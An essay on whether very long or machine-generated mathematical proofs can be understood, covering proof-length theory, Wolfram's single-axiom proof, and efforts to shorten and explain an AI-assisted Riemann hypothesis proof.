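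Forbidding an axiom can make proofs much longer, even if the axiom doesn't let us prove anything new about the subject we are interested in. Gödel–Bernays set theory extends the standard theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice, by adding "classes", which are collections that may be too large to be sets. The two theories prove the same theorems about sets, but Pudlak shows that some of these theorems have much shorter proofs in Gödel–Bernays. An example is the statement that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a tower of n twos. The length of its shortest proof is at most a polynomial in n in Gödel–Bernays, but at least some fixed power of the tower in Zermelo–Fraenkel.

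We could keep two proofs, a short one to read and a long one to put through the filter. This would suit a mathematician who believes the forbidden axiom but would rather not depend on it. It would help a constructivist less if the short proof relied on excluded middle.

### Are very long proofs unintelligible?

So far we have only shown that some theorems have no proof short enough to read in a given system. It doesn't follow that their proofs are unintelligible.

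Nobody could write out a first-order derivation in Boolos's example, but one is easy to describe. We work out f(5, 5) using the first three premises, then apply premise 5 repeatedly until we reach that number. Anyone who understands this description knows why the derivation works.

Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives a more everyday example. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them live in the same house. We can express this in first-order logic without referring to numbers, by using a separate variable for each person and house. Ketland estimates that the shortest proof in that form would probably have more than 100 million symbols. Yet the non-mathematicians he asked about inferences of this kind found them obvious.

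Short proofs can also be opaque, such as the earlier one that adds the numbers from 1 to 6 in pairs that follow no pattern. A better-known example is the computer-generated proof, only a few pages long, that a single axiom found by Stephen Wolfram is enough for the whole of Boolean algebra. The length of a written proof also depends on how much its author leaves out. Buss quotes the logician Gottlob Frege's 1893 warning that "the length of a proof ought not to be measured by the yard."

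To show that a theorem has no intelligible proof, we would also have to rule out short descriptions of its long proofs. Such a description is itself an argument, usually in a stronger or less formal language. Suppose that some formal system covers every kind of argument that people could ever find convincing, and that a program can check its proofs. The earlier result then applies to this system, so some of its theorems have no short proof in it. These theorems would also have no short description of a pattern that could convince us, and therefore no intelligible proof.

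The argument is weakest in assuming that a single system could cover everything. People might keep finding new axioms they have good reason to accept, and each would make some hard theorems easy to prove. If this can go on without limit, perhaps every theorem eventually gets a short proof. But the new axioms would have to be convincing in their own right. Otherwise we could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, without learning why it is true.

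### Theorems that mathematicians care about

These results don't show whether any theorem that mathematicians want to prove has only enormous proofs. Pudlak wrote that logicians could establish lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems. He said the ideal would be to show that a theorem such as the four color theorem has no short proof in standard set theory, but he considered this a very distant goal.

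One view is that mathematicians have little to worry about, because they are drawn to questions that arise from ideas they already understand rather than choosing statements at random. Most of the known bad cases are sentences that logicians constructed for that purpose.

The best known of the more natural examples has an intelligible proof. Harvey Friedman considered sequences of trees (branching diagrams) in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 points. He showed that if such a sequence is long enough, one of the trees must fit inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove this, but the length of any such proof is at least an exponential tower of a thousand twos. Second-order arithmetic has a short proof, so mathematicians can understand why the result is true.

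The opposite view is that our experience is misleading because we mostly know about theorems whose proofs were short enough for people to find. Some famous open problems may have resisted solution because they have no short proofs, though nobody can currently show this for any particular problem. Pudlak points out that even if somebody proved that a statement had no manageable proof in standard set theory, adding one plausible axiom, such as the claim that standard set theory is consistent, might allow a manageable proof.

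The Riemann hypothesis is not one of the extreme cases. Its shortest formal proof can't be longer than Alpöge's computer-checked proof, and the rewritten version suggests that the shortest is much shorter.

There are probably theorems whose every proof, in a given system, is too long for a person but not for a computer. One candidate is the statement that no proof of up to n symbols in a system derives a contradiction. For some systems, Pudlak's best estimates imply that the shortest proof of this statement within the system has a length roughly proportional to n, so with a suitable n it should fill a few hard disks. But this statement is also artificial, and anyone who already accepts that the system is consistent can see at once that it is true.

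Even if a theorem has a short proof, we may be unable to find it. We could in principle determine whether a statement has a proof of at most a million symbols by checking every text up to that length, but there are far too many to check. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether there might be a much faster method. He considered it quite possible that the time needed to search for a proof of up to n symbols grows only in proportion to n or n². If so, he wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

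Buss argues against this possibility. He assumes that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together, and that some of this difficulty can be expressed as questions about whether a statement has a proof of a certain length. If both assumptions are true, there can't be a fast and reliable method for answering such questions. Mathematicians could then have a checked proof millions of lines long and never find out whether the same theorem has a proof of ten pages.

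## Can an unreadable proof be made readable afterwards?

Mathematicians have made sense of some unreadable machine results within weeks, but one short machine proof remains unexplained after 25 years. So they have to determine case by case whether a proof is badly explained or, in Litt's phrase, too complex for a lifetime.

### From 49 pages to half a page

In the most striking success so far, Maksym Radziwiłł reportedly condensed OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis from 49 pages to half a page. The full Riemann hypothesis puts every nontrivial zero of the zeta function on the line with real part 1/2, while the weaker result allows zeros in a strip around that line. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that OpenAI claims a strip from 1/8 to 7/8 in one manuscript, and in another claims only that no zero has a real part above 11/12.

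Alex Kontorovich said that a human who had done this would have won a Fields Medal at once, as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. According to Superinteressante, though, Radziwiłł called the papers horribly written and said that any mathematics journal would reject them outright. If his half page captures the argument, the 49 pages were hard to read mostly because the argument was badly explained.

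But Radziwiłł was unusually well placed to find the idea. The proof uses techniques that he and Alexander Dunn had developed earlier, so he could probably leave out of his half-page summary much that other readers would have to learn. Superinteressante doesn't reproduce the summary, so it is hard to judge how many people could follow it. OpenAI also notes that people edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it more readable.

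An expert got most of the way to explaining another result from 2026. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a map defined by polynomials stretches volumes by the same factor everywhere, some other polynomial map undoes it. In July Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample.

Anyone can verify the counterexample with a brief calculation, but it looks like an enormous coincidence. According to Terence Tao's count, reported in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a general map of this kind, made of three degree-7 polynomials in three variables, has 360 coefficients that we can choose. For the stretching factor to be constant, 1,329 other quantities must all be zero. We wouldn't normally expect 360 unknowns to satisfy 1,329 equations. Tao rebuilt the example by multiplying simpler polynomials, which explained most of the coincidence, but he noted that one part still had no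 fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

### Cleaning up proofs by hand

Why are machine proofs so untidy in the first place? Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, took Lean proofs of competition problems from published work on AI provers and rewrote them by hand. One of the problems, from 1987, concerns whole numbers x and y that satisfy this equation:

y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517

The task is to find 3x²y². In Macbeth's three-step version of the proof, the equation implies that y² is at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and Lean can then check every case.

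To see why the first step holds, we can rewrite the equation as (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507. The first bracket is at least 1, so the second is at most 507. Among the values of y that remain, only 7 and −7 work. They give x² = 4, so the answer is 3 × 4 × 49 = 588.

Macbeth found that much of the AI-generated text was irrelevant. The models wrote out steps that a single Lean tactic could have handled, apparently because they had not learned how much the tactics could do. She points out that their developers trained them only to produce proofs, without rewarding short or good ones. If that is the cause, developers could reduce the irrelevant text by changing the reward.

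Her examples show that a messy proof can contain a simple argument. They don't show that every messy proof does, because people set competition problems knowing that they have short solutions, and she chose her examples mostly to criticize them.

Macbeth also thinks that removing the clutter is only a start, because there are many tidy ways to prove the same thing and some are easier to understand. She favors proofs with few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm. She describes this style as hard for people to write but easy to read. One example is a 1983 problem about a triangle with sides a, b and c, which asks for a proof that

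a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

Her proof is to write down the following expression, note that it can't be negative, then expand and halve it:

```
  (a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)²
+ (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)²
+ (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²
```

Squares are never negative, and the brackets without squares are all positive because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The expression expands to twice the left-hand side of the inequality.

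A reader can follow this in a few minutes and be certain of the result. But the proof doesn't show where the expression came from, so the reader may not know how to begin proving a similar inequality.

### Shortening proofs automatically

Programs can shorten formal proofs without breaking them, because the kernel checks every change. A program proposes a shorter version, keeps it if the kernel confirms that it still proves the same statement, and then looks for another cut.

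How much this achieves depends on where the program looks. Here is a long-winded proof of `swap_and`:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro both
  have hp : p := And.left both
  have hq : q := And.right both
  have pair : p ∧ q := And.intro hp hq
  have hq' : q := And.right pair
  exact And.intro hq' hp
```

As with the earlier detours, each `have` line proves and names a fact that a later line uses, so there are no unused facts to delete. But the proof joins p and q into `pair` and then takes q back out, although q was already available as `hq`. A program can detect this by replacing `pair` with its definition. The last line can then use `hq` directly, and the program can delete the two lines that are no longer used.

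The same difference appeared on a huge scale with the Riemann proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes a volunteer project called rh-trim, which removed code that the final theorems never used. This shortened the code by at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, a cut of more than 99%. Sernau gave only an outline of the method. He expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then condensed it again. This let him remove repetition across files, which nobody working on one file at a time could have seen. Some parts needed new arguments, including one that avoided a section on Vandiver's conjecture, a different problem in number theory.

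The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled. Rubinstein and Sutherland both checked it and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Sernau's team evidently didn't think the shortest version of the proof was the best one to read, because they released another for that purpose. It has about 300,000 lines of code, roughly four times as many as the shortest version, along with extensive documentation and a guide to the files. Programs have no measure of clarity comparable to a line count, so a system that minimizes length may remove the intermediate results that help a reader.

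Finding those intermediate results seems to be harder for AI systems. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites Tao's observation that AI agents write much longer proofs than people would, and rarely discover by themselves how to reorganize them to make them readable. Sernau's readable version may be a counterexample, since Claude wrote all its code and documentation under human direction. But at its release, Sernau said no mathematician had yet read the new proof through.

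The axiom list did not help with any of this, because the compact proof depends on the same three axioms as the 17 million lines it replaced.

### A proof that nobody has explained in 25 years

The best evidence that some machine proofs stay unintelligible is much shorter than the Riemann proof. In January 2000 Stephen Wolfram found a single axiom from which all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", follows:

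((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

If we read a·b as "a and b are not both true", the axiom is easy to check. When c is false, (a·b)·c and a·((a·c)·a) are both true, so the left side is false, as the axiom requires. The case where c is true is just as quick to check.

The hard part is showing that every law of Boolean algebra follows from this one equation. A program found a proof with 307 steps, most of which combine two earlier equations by using one to rewrite part of the other. The proof ends at a set of axioms from 1913 that were already known to be sufficient for Boolean algebra. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), Wolfram reported that nobody, including himself, had made much progress in understanding it.

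He concentrated on the part of the proof that establishes a·b = b·a, which takes 104 steps, and tried several approaches:

| What Wolfram tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replace every lemma with its own proof | The 104 steps became 83,314 uses of the axiom |
| Name the expressions that occur most often | The proof became no easier to understand |
| Assume 49 lemmas that recur in many related proofs | The 104 steps fell to 51, but were no easier to understand |
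| Find which other operations satisfy each lemma | The answers were complicated and showed no obvious pattern |
| Ask language models | They gave wrong proofs, general essays, or the input repeated |

In another experiment, he assumed two extra lemmas and cut the proof of a related equation from 56 steps to 9. Even those nine steps were very hard to follow, so length isn't what makes this proof hard to read.

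Wolfram suspects that the theorem has no explanation beyond the proof itself. He compares it to simple programs whose behavior we can discover only by running them, a property he calls computational irreducibility, but he hasn't proved that it applies here. He doubts that a new idea will make his proof intelligible, though he accepts that one might. Mathematicians once had to bring in complex numbers, for example, to find the real solutions of some cubic equations.

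Twenty-five years without success also means less if few people spent much of that time trying, and most mathematicians regard the theorem as a curiosity. The language models that Wolfram tested were nearly two years older than the Riemann proof, so it would be worth repeating that test with newer ones.

The unfamiliarity of the lemmas in Wolfram's proof may matter more than the proof's age. Of the lemmas the proof relies on most, Wolfram recognized only one, a·b = b·a. He searched the mathematical literature for the others with the help of language models and found no match. Readers of his proof therefore have almost no familiar results to guide them, whereas readers of the quasi-Riemann proof who knew Radziwiłł and Dunn's earlier work had several.

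### Explaining the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof uses a lot of familiar mathematics. Tao thinks it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting distant areas of mathematics. According to Superinteressante, Filippo Nuccio said the proof seems to contain practically all the number theory of the last 50 years.

This makes the proof demanding, but it also suggests that specialists already understand much of its content. The rh-trim volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools for that argument, and much of it is established theory that Mathlib lacked.

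In the letter announcing the proof, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge predicted that the proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". He was right about the code. Explanations have taken longer, though several appeared within two weeks.

Michael Rubinstein wrote the most informative explanation, with help from several AI systems. Its second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long, and a central step still relies on 13 hypotheses that the draft doesn't prove. For these, a reader would have to go back to the Lean code or trust it. The gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem, because the code contains a complete proof.

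Rubinstein has also set out the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and to exploit the conflict between these two properties. A much simpler example is a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000. It has to be 0, so we know its value without calculating it.

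That is a gain in understanding, since in November many people doubted that the proof contained any idea a person could state. But someone who knows the idea is still far from being able to carry it out.

Others have tried to write out the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. The rh-lean-roadmap project published 1,687 pages, and Bartosz Naskrecki prepared a 1,155-page version. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody had independently reviewed either one in full. A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to produce what it believes was the first readable account of the complete proof. In *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević told srednja.hr that the team had also made the argument's logical structure much clearer.

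These lengths are consistent with an early estimate by Abhishek Saha. Head Topics reports that he expected mathematicians working together to get the proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000. A specialist would need months to read a thousand pages, but that is far shorter than the 250,000 pages of Alpöge's joke.

There is also an early sign that the method can be reused, which was one of the tests of understanding. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. The formalization compiled in an outside check the next day and used three additional axioms, which the company had declared. Someone still had to confirm that these axioms correctly state the published theorems they stand for.

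If the extension is correct, a person or an AI system was able to adapt the argument within ten days. But an AI system might be able to do this without anyone understanding the proof better, so the announcement is weaker evidence of human understanding than the same result from a mathematician working without AI would have been.

### A human-written proof that nobody has verified

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, another claimed proof appeared, with almost the opposite difficulties. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for nearly 12 years without using AI. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft on his blog. The claimed result was broader than Alpöge's theorem because it covered the Hecke L-functions, which include the Dirichlet L-functions.

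The draft had not been formally checked, and on page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Vakil then added that he was taking no position on whether Masullo's strategy was correct.

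Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate and had spent months reading the draft, considered it credible and without major gaps. Masullo said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination", as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Some specialists preferred to wait before giving an opinion because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed.

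By the end of November, the argument had not held up as a proof, but nobody had shown that the strategy was hopeless. Datta still described the argument as incomplete on 29 November in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*.

Masullo can presumably explain why he expects his conclusion to hold, and other mathematicians can discuss his reasons with him, but they don't know whether his argument works. With Alpöge's proof, mathematicians knew on the first weekend that the argument worked, but had to start looking for the reasons. Knowing this helps anyone writing an explanation, because they can compare each step with a complete proof.

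### Who will do the explaining?

Even a proof that could be explained may stay unread if nobody has a reason to spend months on it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that this will become the main difficulty. He divides the solution of a problem into five stages:

1. **Generation:** someone finds a proof.
2. **Verification:** someone checks that it is correct.
3. **Exposition:** someone writes it up clearly.
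4. **Digestion:** other mathematicians absorb it and use it in their own work.
5. **Canonicalization:** the result enters textbooks in its most natural form, often with a better proof than the first one.

AI systems and proof assistants have sped up generating and verifying proofs far more than the later stages. Tao expects a backlog to build up wherever a fast stage feeds a slow one, and calls this "proof indigestion". There are early signs of it on a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős. The site has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for many of them no expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for the argument. Some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to do so themselves.

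Mathematicians have traditionally given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. This worked reasonably well while proofs were scarce, because people who found a hard proof usually developed new techniques, taught them to students and wrote about them. A machine can now produce the proof without doing these things. Tao therefore wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and the other work that turns a proof into common knowledge.

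I find the argument about incentives persuasive. If number theorists end up learning more from Rubinstein's draft than they did from the original 17 million lines of code, it would be a mistake to reward only the code.

Tao also proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and that a proof no human can properly explain should be considered incomplete, even if a program has verified it. He warned in August that a major result of this kind might soon appear. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, released three weeks later, as exactly the case he had foreseen.

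The rule makes more sense for journals than for the first release of a proof. If Alpöge had kept his code private until he could lecture on it, nobody outside his company could have shortened it, extended it or started to explain it. He could have released the proof and still waited for a journal's approval and full credit. Applying the rule at the journal stage would preserve the incentive Tao wants and still let others help digest the proof.

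### Explanations written by AI models

The models that produce the proofs may also explain them. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales already asks an AI system for the new ideas and the general picture before he fills in the details, according to Superinteressante. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine tried to read the original text of a paper by Claude and gave up after two hours. He said that there was something in it but that it was too complicated and "not human".

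The serious weakness of a model's explanation is that the kernel has checked only the proof. In a footnote, Alpöge warned that he had based his account of Claude's part of the argument on a machine-written summary, and that it "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he referred doubtful readers to the Lean code. The code can settle whether the theorem holds, but not whether the summary is accurate. Even a full research paper can differ from its formal version, as Hansen's team found with Navier–Stokes.

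Readers may not notice when an explanation is wrong. Tao told Live Science that weak mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasizing the wrong things, and that AI has "broken that signal". A model's explanation can also be too smooth when it is correct. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled, and so where to slow down. Tao worries that heavily polished AI prose will remove these clues and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

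Lean's kernel can check part of a model's explanation of a proof. If the explanation includes a lemma, the model can state the lemma in Lean and prove it, and we can use the dependency graph to confirm that the theorem's proof uses it. But Lean can't check whether the lemma is the main idea or the reason the theorem is true.

We found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 6 by making three pairs that each add up to 7. Suppose a correct formal proof comes with a model-generated explanation that the method works because there is an even number of terms, so every number has a partner. The explanation sounds right, but a reader who believed it would wrongly conclude that the method fails for the numbers from 1 to 7. There we can make three pairs that each add up to 8 and then add the 4 left in the middle, for a total of 28. The reader would discover the mistake only by trying the method on a new problem.
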